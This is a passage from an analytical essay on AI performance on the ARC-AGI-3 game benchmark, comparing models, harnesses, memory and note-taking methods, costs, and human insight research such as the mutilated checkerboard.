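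People, like the models, can think without using moves, but they forget more easily. The players in San Francisco had no paper to write on, while the models could keep notes under both harnesses. A person who forgets what a button did may have to press it again, which counts as another move.

People also had little reason to save moves. They earned money for finishing games during a limited session, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. Some players restarted a level to solve it more neatly, without being paid for it. Part of Astra's advantage therefore probably comes from a different balance between thinking and acting. To find out how much, researchers could give people paper and plenty of time, and pay them more for using fewer moves.

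Results at different reasoning settings give some idea of how much thinking matters for Astra:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally raised scores, although the low setting did worse than "none". With the Provider Adapter harness, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", so long deliberation before each move can't be the main reason for its high score. But that run cost more than the one on the high setting, which suggests that the model still processed a great deal of text.

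Whether to count thinking as well as moves depends on the purpose of the comparison. Chollet's definition of intelligence leaves out computation. The Foundation accepts that time, computation and risk are also resources, but made what it calls an "opinionated decision" to use moves as a single measure for all of them. This suits problems in which acting uses far more resources than thinking. A chemist whose experiments each take a month would gladly let a machine think for a day to avoid one. Someone who needs an answer in five minutes would care more about the time, which RHAE doesn't measure.

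### What it costs

ARC Prize reports that Astra's 99.9% run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817 at retail prices, or about $342 a game. The 62.7% run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. Every Astra run that ARC Prize reported cost more than the $10,000 limit in the testing policy it had published by November.

Astra cost roughly ten times as much per finished game as people did, assuming that people do about as well on the semi-private games as on the public ones. A session of about nine games with a human player cost $115, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game the player finished. People finished 42% of their attempts at the public games, so each game they finished cost about $35.

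ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game costs less than a tenth of a cent. It considers this a closer comparison with AI than the participants' pay. However, a model's retail price covers more than electricity, including the company's hardware and profits. A direct comparison of energy use would require knowing how much electricity Astra used.

In the Standard harness, Astra's run with no reasoning cost $49,791, nearly twice as much as its run at the maximum reasoning setting, and scored much lower. One likely explanation is that a model that reasons less makes more moves, and each move adds the cost of rereading the game state and its notes.

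Machines can also play these games far more cheaply than Astra does. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, running on one graphics processor for nine hours without an internet connection. Renting such a processor for that long probably costs tens of dollars at most. The system uses a compressed version of an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. On the competition's private games, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Faisal reports that nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

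Because Frieder built the system specifically for this competition and its sister contest on the older puzzles, we can't infer from its score how a general model would do with a new kind of task. The running cost also leaves out the work that went into building the system. Still, the result shows that a machine no longer needs thousands of dollars' worth of computing to finish most of an unfamiliar game in a reasonable number of moves.

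## Whether the model or the software around it does the learning

Frieder's system and GPT-6 Astra both learned unfamiliar games without changing the model's weights during play. They had to store what they learned outside the weights, and the software around a model largely determines what carries over from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with one version of that software and 99.9% with another, which raises the question of how much of the learning the model does.

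### Four places to keep a discovery

Suppose a player presses a button on move 12 and a gate opens on the far side of the board. On move 90 the player needs that gate. A person will probably remember the button. A machine can keep the discovery in four places:

| Place | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A lasting change in how the model responds, which takes up no room in the context | The exact record of events. Later training can also overwrite it |
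| Context (the text and images in view) | The boards just before and after the move | Whatever no longer fits. Models also use very long contexts less reliably |
| Hidden reasoning | The conclusion that the button opens the gate, along with plans and rejected ideas | Everything, if the software deletes it after each move |
| Files and notes | Whatever the model or the software writes down, for as long as the file exists | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |

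Hidden reasoning also takes up room in the context if the software keeps it. It needs its own row because companies don't show it to users and software can delete it without changing the visible conversation.

### Training on the test itself

Test-time training adjusts a network's weights using the examples in the task it has to solve. It suits the older ARC puzzles, which each come with a few solved examples. The ARC Prize Foundation calls it the breakthrough of its 2024 competition, where a system using it scored 53.5% on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The 2020 winner scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA won with 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using a model with 4 billion weights, artificial practice puzzles and test-time training.

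Vakde describes a simple version in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. The program turns each pair of grids into a sequence and trains a small network from scratch on all the sequences, including the solved examples from the test puzzles but not the answers it has to find. The network also learns a separate code for each puzzle, so that it can apply what it learns from one puzzle to others without mixing up their rules. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

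This kind of learning can work with very little data. CompressARC, which won one of ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a small system that solved 32.5% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and removing test-time training was one of the two changes that reduced its performance most.

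A game is a harder case because the player has to use up moves to get any examples to train on. People who use a commercial model through a company's servers also can't normally retrain it during a game. The leading results on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depend on context, hidden reasoning and notes.

### What the official harnesses keep

ARC Prize's Standard harness works roughly like this:

1. The software sends the model its instructions, the recent conversation and the current board as text.
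2. The model reasons in private, then writes a visible reply that contains an action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The software carries out the action, keeps the visible reply and throws the private reasoning away.
4. When the conversation gets too long, the software deletes the oldest messages.

The Provider Adapter harness changes the last two steps. It keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning.

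OpenAI explained in July 2026 why it thought these details mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, but it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's staff looked at its attempts and saw that it thought for a long time before each move and made little progress. They blamed the harness. After every move, the model could see its past actions and brief notes but not the reasoning behind those actions, so it had to work out the game again. It also lost the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

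A board has 4,096 cells, so the limit of 175,000 characters leaves room for at most 42 boards, and even a short game can take more than 150 moves. A note written early in the game disappears with its message unless the model has copied the note into a newer message.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its products, one that retains reasoning and one that condenses old history. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

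OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found the same pattern in its own tests of Astra. It reported that Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, counting only the cases solved with both harnesses. The reasoning setting may have mattered so much more with the Standard harness because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions has to work them out again before it can choose a move, which takes more reasoning.

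The model produced all of the retained reasoning, and the harness adds no information about the game, so the extra points seem to come from the model. Gains from condensing are a little harder to attribute, because something has to select what to leave out, and a company can train its models to do this well.

### How a harness can carry knowledge

Some harnesses do much more than remember. In the extreme case, a harness released by the ARC Prize Foundation scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people made, without learning anything. The Foundation published it to show why its official leaderboard excludes scores on public games.

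Before the launch, the Foundation also hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried the harnesses on all the public games. With one built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The Foundation concluded that leading models could read the boards well enough, and that a harness engineered for games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

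The tr87 result supports the point about reading the boards but fits poorly with the point about carrying over, because tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had seen. The harness evidently helped with one new game and not with another. The failure on bp35 may have more to do with the model than with the harness, since bp35 is also one of the hardest public games for people.

The Foundation distinguishes overfitting to particular games from overfitting to this type of game. A harness could contain nothing about the game tr87 but still include a lot of advice that suits ARC-AGI-3, such as looking for small coloured shapes that might be buttons. Its score would then partly measure how well its designers understood this type of game.

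### Memory by itself

Researchers have to add memory without adding advice to find out what memory contributes. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this. The group also works at Duke, and ARC Prize describes it as an early partner in testing the games, so its harness is probably related to the one in the Foundation's experiment.

They started with a coding agent, a model that can write and run programs and keep files. After each move, their software adds an entry to a text file with the move number, level, score, the model's short plan, the action and the resulting board. The file leaves nothing out, so nobody has to guess in advance what will matter. In one game it grew to more than 320,000 lines, far more than a model can read at once, but the model can search it with code, for example to find every move after which the score changed.

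On the public games, with at most 500 moves per game, the log raised average scores by 16 to 21 percentage points for each of three leading models. The results for GPT-5.5 show what made the difference:

| What the agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| All the usual tools, no log | 24.0% |
| The log, which it could only read | 23.1% |
| The log and a text search | 27.2% |
| The log, a text search and Python | 38.3% |
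| The log and all the usual tools | 41.2% |

A complete log helped little when the model could only read it. Most of the gain came when the model could also write programs to analyse it. Once the model had the log, its own notes hardly mattered. When the researchers deleted all its other files after every call to the model, the score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%. Without the log, deleting the files lowered the score by about four points.

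The benefit also varied between games. The agent did well with or without the log in games where the current board shows most of what a player needs to know. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, the agent scored 100% on all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. It wrote a simulation of the game without being told to, extended it as new levels added switches, and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves.

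PRO-LONG's instructions to the model are about 30 lines long. WorldModeler, a rival harness, has about 600 lines of instructions for writing and maintaining a simulator, and it adds helper scripts, two assistant agents and images of the board. WorldModeler scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5 in a single run of each game. PRO-LONG averaged 41.2%, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the extra guidance added little or nothing to what a good memory and a programming language already provided.

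Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a similar case. The company's harness split the work between an orchestrating agent and specialised assistants that explored, theorised, tested and solved. It scored 36.08% with Opus 4.6, compared with about 0.2% for the model alone. Fox and colleagues rescored those runs under the newer rules and got 39.0%. PRO-LONG scored 42.4% with the same model and no assistants.

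Running code is a separate advantage that people in the test centre didn't have. When ARC Prize tested Astra with PRO-LONG, the model wrote a maze solver for the game tu93, then programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and then one that checked its predictions against what had happened. ARC Prize says such results describe the model and its tools together. That is fair, but the model wrote the programs. A person who solved a puzzle by writing a program would get credit for solving it, though not in a contest against people without computers.

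NVIDIA (2026) made a stronger claim for the harness, reporting that its agent system, AVO, finished all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100% using Claude Opus 5. The company says the model scores about 30% by itself. AVO adds persistent memory, tools, and a supervisor that can step in when the main agent stops making progress. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up programs for graphics processors, where it tried more than 500 approaches and beat a leading program by up to 10.5%. Its design is therefore less likely to depend on knowledge of ARC games.

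The comparison with 30% is weaker than it looks. NVIDIA's baseline is presumably ARC Prize's official 30.2% for Opus 5, which comes from the semi-private games, while AVO played the public ones. NVIDIA also says it changed the tools and evaluation method for ARC-AGI-3, which could have introduced the designers' knowledge into the system. And because AVO adds memory, tools and supervision together, we can't tell from its score which of them the model needed.

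### Small models without the internet

The annual competition is a useful check because the systems must run offline on limited hardware. Teams can't use the strongest commercial models, so clever software might matter more.

In June 2026 it was not obvious that the software around the model did the learning. The leading entry at the competition's first milestone was The Duck, by Tufa Labs, which used a model with 27 billion weights. It turned the board into Python variables, let the model write code to explore them, and dropped the oldest messages along the way. According to ARC Prize, the team found that handmade tools made the model play worse, and credited its progress to better models and to letting the model see pictures. The third-place entry, forge, included software for proposing several moves and choosing between them, but its best run had all of that switched off.

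The runner-up, Reki, did include knowledge from its designers. Its rules for trial clicks favoured small shapes in rare colours that looked like buttons, and it stopped clicking on any kind of object that had never responded.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) then showed how much such knowledge can help a weak model. It used the same model and hardware as The Duck, but its software picked out objects on the board using built-in assumptions about how objects behave. The system scored 16.53% on hidden games, almost 14 times The Duck's score, which implies that The Duck scored little more than 1%. This result is largely compatible with Tufa Labs's finding, because a model may play worse with somebody else's tools for choosing moves and still benefit from help identifying objects.

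By the end of the competition, the best systems, including Frieder's, scored above 70%. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games or give the system a learned strategy for exploring. During a game, the system learned only through its context and its files, including reusable scripts. In that respect, it resembles PRO-LONG more than Reki.

Memory alone does not explain the score, and Frieder concludes that no single component does. For each contest, one of the submissions Frieder selected used weights from earlier reinforcement learning. The ARC-AGI-3 version loaded these weights after six hours of play. The software also recorded the system's play for use in training. So some of the weights had been trained beforehand for this kind of task, although none changed in response to a test game.

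### What should count as help

These features differ in how much they contribute beyond the model's own experience of a game:

| Feature | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Keeping hidden reasoning between moves | Memory only |
| A complete log of moves and boards | Memory only |
| Condensing old history | Memory, plus some judgement about what to keep |
| Running programs | Computing power, useful for many tasks |
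| A supervisor that steps in when progress stalls | General advice about solving problems |
| Instructions to write a simulator and search it for a plan | A strategy that suits games with fixed rules |
| Software that picks out objects on the board | Knowledge of this type of game |
| Rules about which shapes to click | Knowledge of this type of game |
| Recorded human solutions | The answers |

The ARC Prize Foundation argues for a bare setup on the grounds that a general learner should not need anyone to prepare it for a new kind of task. Its April paper compared the ideal test to a person walking into the test centre for the first time, with no tools and no advice. If a model needs special software for each new type of problem, people are still supplying some of the intelligence. But the Foundation expected the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models. Its example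 is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outsiders to prompt GPT-3 and which OpenAI later built into its o1 model.

OpenAI argues that people in the test centre could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A model without that ability has to reconstruct its understanding from a list of moves and short notes, which is a different task from learning the game. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so the bare setup also tests them under conditions they were not trained for.

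Separating memory from task knowledge resolves most of this disagreement. The Foundation objects to knowledge supplied by designers, and a model's own earlier thoughts contain none. Chollet largely accepted this. In a reply reported by The Decoder, he said that general-purpose settings were fair if companies had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and all customers could use them. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but could accept that if they reported the settings and the cost.

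The Standard harness is still disputed. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. That seems reasonable to expect of a very capable system, since the model can write down whatever it needs, and Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that good notes can make up for much of the thinking lost after each move. But the score measures note-taking as well as learning. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do worse, and few people would conclude that they had become a slower learner.

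With the Provider Adapter harness, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that passes from one move to the next, so it has to trust that a company's features supply only memory. The Standard harness requires less trust, but still some, because a company could run tools on its own servers without outsiders knowing.

Most of the progress in 2026 must have come from models becoming much better at learning these games, because the best official score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November with essentially the same bare setup. Richer harnesses produced high scores sooner and with weaker models. When the harness adds only memory, the model still guesses the rules, tests them and draws the conclusions, and the harness keeps those conclusions available.

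### What survives after the game

ARC Prize's harnesses keep a model's notes only until the end of a game, and the model's weights don't change. A model that has finished 54 games therefore starts the 55th with nothing it learned from the earlier ones.

Continual learning aims to make a system keep improving as it works. The obvious method is to keep training the model's weights, but training a network on new tasks tends to make it worse at old ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. Storing what the system learns in files avoids the problem, because the system can add a new file without changing the others.

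Fox and colleagues tested lasting memory with NetHack, a dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 moves and ends for good when the player's character dies. They gave each agent five lives in a row and let PRO-LONG keep its log from one life to the next. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got that far would win. In the first life, the log made a modest difference. After five lives, the average best score with GPT-5.6 was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. With Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%.

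The agents clearly used their earlier failures, but all five lives started from the same random seed, so the agents probably saw at least part of the same dungeon again. Some of the gain may come from remembering where things were, which wouldn't help in a new dungeon.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) describes a test that measures how well a system remembers old tasks separately from how much it improves at new ones. The system works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule appears eight times, with a different grid each time and often after a long gap. The system can see a solved example for a one-point penalty, and each wrong answer also adds a one-point penalty. Failing a puzzle brings the maximum penalty of 16 points. The system then attempts new grids for the same 25 rules, followed by 100 puzzles with rules it has not seen.

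The researchers compared each system with a copy whose memory they wiped before every puzzle. The table gives the share of points that memory saved on new grids for familiar rules:

| What the system kept | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The solved examples it had paid for | 37% | 44% |
| A program for each rule, stored automatically | 65% | 81% |
| Notes of its own choosing | −1% | 12% |
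| Notes, with expert guidance on what to store | 3% | 74% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | Not tested |

Without guidance, the models took notes that helped them less than a simple list of the examples they had already seen. GLM did well only when the researchers told it to write, check and reuse a program for each rule, so much of the credit belongs to the researchers. Harnesses that let a model manage its own memory are common. For example, Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one for ARC-AGI-3 in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and edits its own instructions. Lenton and colleagues used a different harness that Karten helped to build, and their results suggest that a model can have such abilities without using them well.

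On unfamiliar rules, the changes to Qwen's weights saved 29%, while notes and stored programs saved little or nothing. This is the clearest evidence here that experience made a machine better at learning something new. The same network saved 57% on rules it had met before, which shows that forgetting need not undo earlier learning, at least over 200 puzzles. Lenton and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones alone, which probably helped limit forgetting.

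But Qwen learned this by imitating GLM, not from its own experience. GLM is a more capable model and could read expert advice that the researchers kept from Qwen. Methods without a stronger teacher, such as reinforcement learning, failed when the researchers tried them. Other researchers have had more success training a system on its own attempts. SOAR, another of ARC Prize's 2025 award winners, trains a language model on records of its own searches for programs, and solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1. Qwen and GLM are also much weaker than the leading models, which may take better notes.

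People have a modest advantage that isn't visible in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Each participant at the San Francisco test centre tried about nine games in a session, and could apply what they learned about how such games tend to work to later ones. The models had to start each game afresh. Nobody has measured how much this helped people. It may not have helped much, because the designers tried to make every game different and, as the number scrabble experiment suggested, people don't always carry over what they know.

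Still, a person can gain something from a week of playing games without being retrained overnight or told what to write down. A machine with a log can recall the exact position of every piece 5,000 moves ago, which no person can do, but it is much worse at turning that record into skill at the next game.

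## Whether machines rebuild a representation that has failed

Even a perfect record of a game won't help much if the player has the wrong idea of how the game works. More searching then only uses up moves, and the player has to revise the representation. Psychologists have studied how people do this for about a century, usually with puzzles in which the obvious description doesn't lead to a solution.

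### The mutilated checkerboard

A checkerboard has 64 squares, and a domino covers two neighbouring ones, so 32 dominoes can cover the board. Removing two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them?

Most people start by placing dominoes. Their problem space consists of partly covered boards, and each move adds or removes a domino. An attempt often ends with two uncovered squares that don't touch, so they try again. There are far too many arrangements to go through, since even the complete board can be covered in 12,988,816 ways.

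Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one white square, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement of dominoes can cover the board. A solver that describes the board by the number of squares of each colour, instead of by their positions, can reach this conclusion without searching through arrangements.

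Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied how people find this argument in *In Search of Insight* (1990). They used four versions of the board: a blank grid, an ordinary coloured board, one with "black" or "pink" written on each square, and one with "bread" or "butter". People were slowest with the blank grid and fastest with "bread" and "butter", probably because they are used to ignoring the colours of a checkerboard, whereas these words are odd enough to need explaining and obviously form a pair. Hints about the colours or words also helped.

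Kaplan and Simon concluded that successful solvers notice what stays the same across their failures, for example that the two leftover squares are always the same color. One graduate student worked on the puzzle for 18 hours and filled 61 pages with notes without solving it. On Kaplan and Simon's account, finding a new representation is a kind of search, and a good cue can make it much shorter.

### How people get past an impasse

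Ohlsson explains an impasse as a side effect of experience. The way people first see a problem sometimes brings the wrong knowledge to mind. In *A cognitive procedure for representation change in verbal insight problems*, Patrick, Ahmed and colleagues borrow two ways of escaping an impasse from Ohlsson's theory. Re-encoding means describing part of the problem differently, and constraint relaxation means dropping an assumption that the problem never imposed.

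Matchstick puzzles with Roman numerals show both. Suppose the solver has to make XI = III + III true by moving one stick. The X looks like a single symbol, but it is made of two crossed sticks, and moving one turns it into a V, giving VI = III + III. The equation III = III + III is harder because the solver has to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign, which means giving up the assumption that only the numbers can change.

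A rival theory is that people monitor their progress and look for a different kind of move when they are not getting closer to the goal fast enough. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* found some support for both theories, but Ohlsson's predicted performance better. The two are largely compatible, because progress monitoring mainly explains when people give up on an approach and Ohlsson's theory mainly explains what they do next. The change in representation can be abrupt. *Tracing cognitive processes in insight problem solving* tracked people's eye movements as they worked on matchstick puzzles, and argues that standard statistical tests miss the sudden shifts.

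Patrick and colleagues also tried to teach people to change representations. They trained some participants to compare their interpretation of a problem with its exact wording and look for inconsistencies. Some game-playing software gets a machine to do something similar, comparing its interpretation of a game with the record of that game.

### Predict, compare, repair

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness in which a language model writes its picture of a game as a computer program. In ls20, for example, the player moves through a maze with a symbol that has to match the goal in shape and colour. The process goes roughly like this:

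1. The model writes code that divides the grid into objects, such as walls, the symbol and markers on the floor, and records their properties.
2. It adds rules for what each action does to those objects.
3. The software runs the program on every move made so far and lists any wrong predictions.
4. The model repairs the program and the software checks the whole record again.
5. The model searches for a plan inside the program, which costs no moves in the real game.
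6. The software carries out the plan one move at a time, and cancels the rest as soon as a prediction fails.

On level 3 of ls20, the program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. The program had correctly predicted 138 of the 139 moves so far. After the model added a rule that a certain kind of marker changes the symbol's colour, the program correctly predicted all 139. A search through 795 positions then found a 15-move route to the goal.

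Checking the whole record matters because a repair can break something that used to work. Zeng and colleagues also ran a version without this check. In ar25, a game about mirrored shapes, the model changed how its program identified the selected piece. The new program did better on the current level, but it got only one of 16 recorded moves from the first level right, while the old program had gotten all 16 right.

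Cancelling the plan matters too. In a version without that step, the model's 43-move plan for level 2 of ls20 relied on refuelling at the same station more than once. The first move showed that a station disappears after use. The software still carried out the other 42 moves, including a trip back to where the station had been, and the player ran out of energy.

### Wrong pictures that survived

In spring 2026, leading models with only the basic harness often failed to make such repairs. ARC Prize examined 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the agents' findings by hand. The staff found three recurring errors.

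The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it should aim the container and use the paint to copy the picture in the corner.

The second error was mistaking the game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 identified ls20 as possibly Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, it described "bricks at the top and a paddle" and an object in the middle that might be the ball.

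The third was to win a level without understanding why. In ka59, the player has to match shapes and push them. Opus finished the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported the active piece. That level was simple enough to win with this mistaken theory. The second level was not, and Opus never recovered after deciding that it should click on each target to fill it. The win had seemed to confirm the theory, so Opus kept the theory despite later evidence against it.

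Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even if it was wrong. GPT-5.5 tended to consider more theories and was more likely to mention the right one, but often failed to act on it. In the game ar25, it identified the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A player therefore has to keep a good theory long enough to use it, as well as be quick to drop a bad one.

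This analysis has two weaknesses. GPT-5.5 doesn't normally show its reasoning, so ARC Prize ran it in a special mode with instructions to explain more, and it may have played differently than in the official test. ARC Prize also didn't analyse people's thinking in the same way, and some of the people who got stuck on these games may have made the same mistakes.

### Repairs that worked

Later models did better, at least with more helpful software. One of the clearest examples is level 6 of ka59, a harder level of the game Opus 4.7 couldn't beat. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a harness in which the model can write a program of the game but doesn't have to. On this level, GPT-5.6 Sol had to get two pieces past barriers using pistons that extend at intervals. In its program, it assumed that every piston extends downwards. A search through all 6,888 situations it could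 reach under that assumption found no way to win.

Two of the pistons hung from a ceiling and one stood on a floor. Sol guessed that a piston extends away from the surface it is attached to. The first move of its new plan confirmed this, and the twelfth showed that a piston could also carry a piece upwards. Sol finished the level in 45 moves, compared with a human baseline of 132.

This is closer to a human impasse than the ls20 repair was, because it was triggered by Sol's failure to find any solution. It also shows an advantage programs have over people, who can't be sure they have tried everything when they are stuck on the checkerboard. Sol's search was complete, and since every level of these games has a solution, some part of its representation had to be wrong.

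A program can predict moves accurately even when the player has the wrong goal, and checking its predictions against past moves can't expose that mistake if the player has never won. In the game sk48, Claude Opus 4.8 had a program that repeatedly reproduced every observed move, but it had not identified the goal. It treated the goal as lining up coloured blocks horizontally, then as stacking them vertically, and then tried variations on these ideas. After 314 moves it had not finished any level. The same model finished all eight levels in another run, in which the software prompted a repair whenever a prediction failed.

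Software can also prompt a model to look for something it has missed. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) mentions a run in which GPT-5.5 made 1,008 moves on the first level of sk48, which has a human baseline of 61. Rodionov then added a prompt for attempts that fail after many moves. It asks what the model might have overlooked and tells it to form a new hypothesis and a different plan. The average score on the public games rose from 74.8% to 82.0%. Rodionov also made the game software faster and ran each version only once, so the prompt may not account for the whole increase. But the prompt works much like the hints that Kaplan and Simon gave, and the higher score suggests that some of the model's trouble came from failing to reconsider its approach at the right time.

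### Astra's notation and tools

By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing very compact descriptions of games in its notes. In s5i5, a game with mechanisms that change length, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Another note lists the screen position of the button for each operation. In wa30, a short line gives the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player is carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise.

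These notes leave out most of the board and keep only the few facts that affect what to do next. They are a good sign that Astra can build a representation. They are weaker evidence that it can revise one, because the published examples show a notation that already works but not what it replaced.

The programs that Astra wrote for tu93 with the PRO-LONG harness show more clearly how its picture of the game changed. Astra started with a maze solver and later added rules for combat and patrols. Lehmann and colleagues describe a repair in the same game in more detail. GPT-5.6 Sol's program predicted that the player could safely step into a patrol's square because the patrol would move away. The step was safe, but because the patrol exploded. Sol added a rule that contact from the side destroys a patrol, and the revised program reproduced all 168 moves of the game so far. A search then found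 a 12-move route to the goal, which Sol followed.

In both cases the earlier description was incomplete but basically correct. The game was still a maze, and the models could add to the description without starting again.

### Does the written notation do the work?

Nobody has tested whether Astra's notes explain its success, though they seem to. Researchers could rewrite the notes as ordinary sentences with the same content, let Astra continue from them, and see whether it plays worse. They could also change one symbol in the notes, such as the symbol for a mechanism's length, and see whether Astra's moves change to match.

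Several experiments on other models come close to testing this. Zeng and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on ten of the hardest public games. It scored 72.9% with the full harness and 58.8% when a prose description replaced the program. In one level of cn04, it needed 1,219 moves with prose and 279 with the program. But prose can't be run, so the model presumably also lost most of the benefit of automatic checks and searches. When the researchers kept the program and removed only the planning tools, the model scored 59.2%, almost the same as with prose. So the program may help mainly because a computer can run it.

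Rodionov's experiment separates these things better, because all four versions could run Python whenever they liked. They differed in what the model had to maintain: a written description, a program as well, a program that it regularly had to simplify, or a simplified program that it also had to check against the exact record. These are the average scores on the 25 public games:

| Model and reasoning setting | Text | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked |
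|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, very high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, very high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Having to maintain a program clearly helped in only one of the four settings, and GPT-5.5 did better with text alone. The version with checks always came first, though sometimes narrowly. It also had ready-made templates and tools, so the checks may not account for all of its lead. Each figure comes from one run of each game, so the small differences mean little. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting and an updated harness, the text version finished all 183 levels and scored 96.0%, compared with 98.8% for the version with checks.

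For the newest models, the program hardly affects the score. Lehmann and colleagues repeated their study in late 2026 with two GPT-6.2 models, Claude Fable 5.2, and Claude Opus 5.5. Every version averaged at least 98.68% on the public games, including the one with no program. The GPT-6.2 models needed roughly 3% to 6% fewer moves with a program. The Claude models almost never used the program tools unless the software forced them to. When forced, Fable 5.2 needed at least 12% fewer moves and Opus 5.5 about 6% fewer than without a program. All these games are public, so the models may have seen material about them in training.

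Every version in these three studies could still keep written notes. Fox and colleagues came closer to removing the notes, and found that a model with a complete log of the game hardly needed its own.

Notes in ordinary language seem to help while a model is still unsure. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) tested a system that kept both a program and notes. Without the notes, the system needed more moves and more rounds of reprogramming per level on a set of five games. The notes recorded rejected explanations and open questions, which are hard to express in a program that has to make a definite prediction. When the program failed, the model could go back to them.

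### Evidence from inside networks

A model's notes may also not match how it represents a problem internally. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some internal pathways estimated the answer while others worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as children learn at school.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network's representation by giving the network a new question about a familiar subject. The history of astronomy inspired their test. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately, but Isaac Newton's law of gravity also explained the orbits and applied to many other questions. The researchers trained a network on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted almost perfectly where planets would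 go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet.

According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers looked for the formula that best fitted them in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which has no physical meaning. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

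The comparison is a little unfair to the network. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall together in a vacuum. The orbits therefore contained very little information about the planet's mass, which is part of the formula, while the comparison model was given that mass. That could explain why the network got the masses wrong, but it doesn't easily explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

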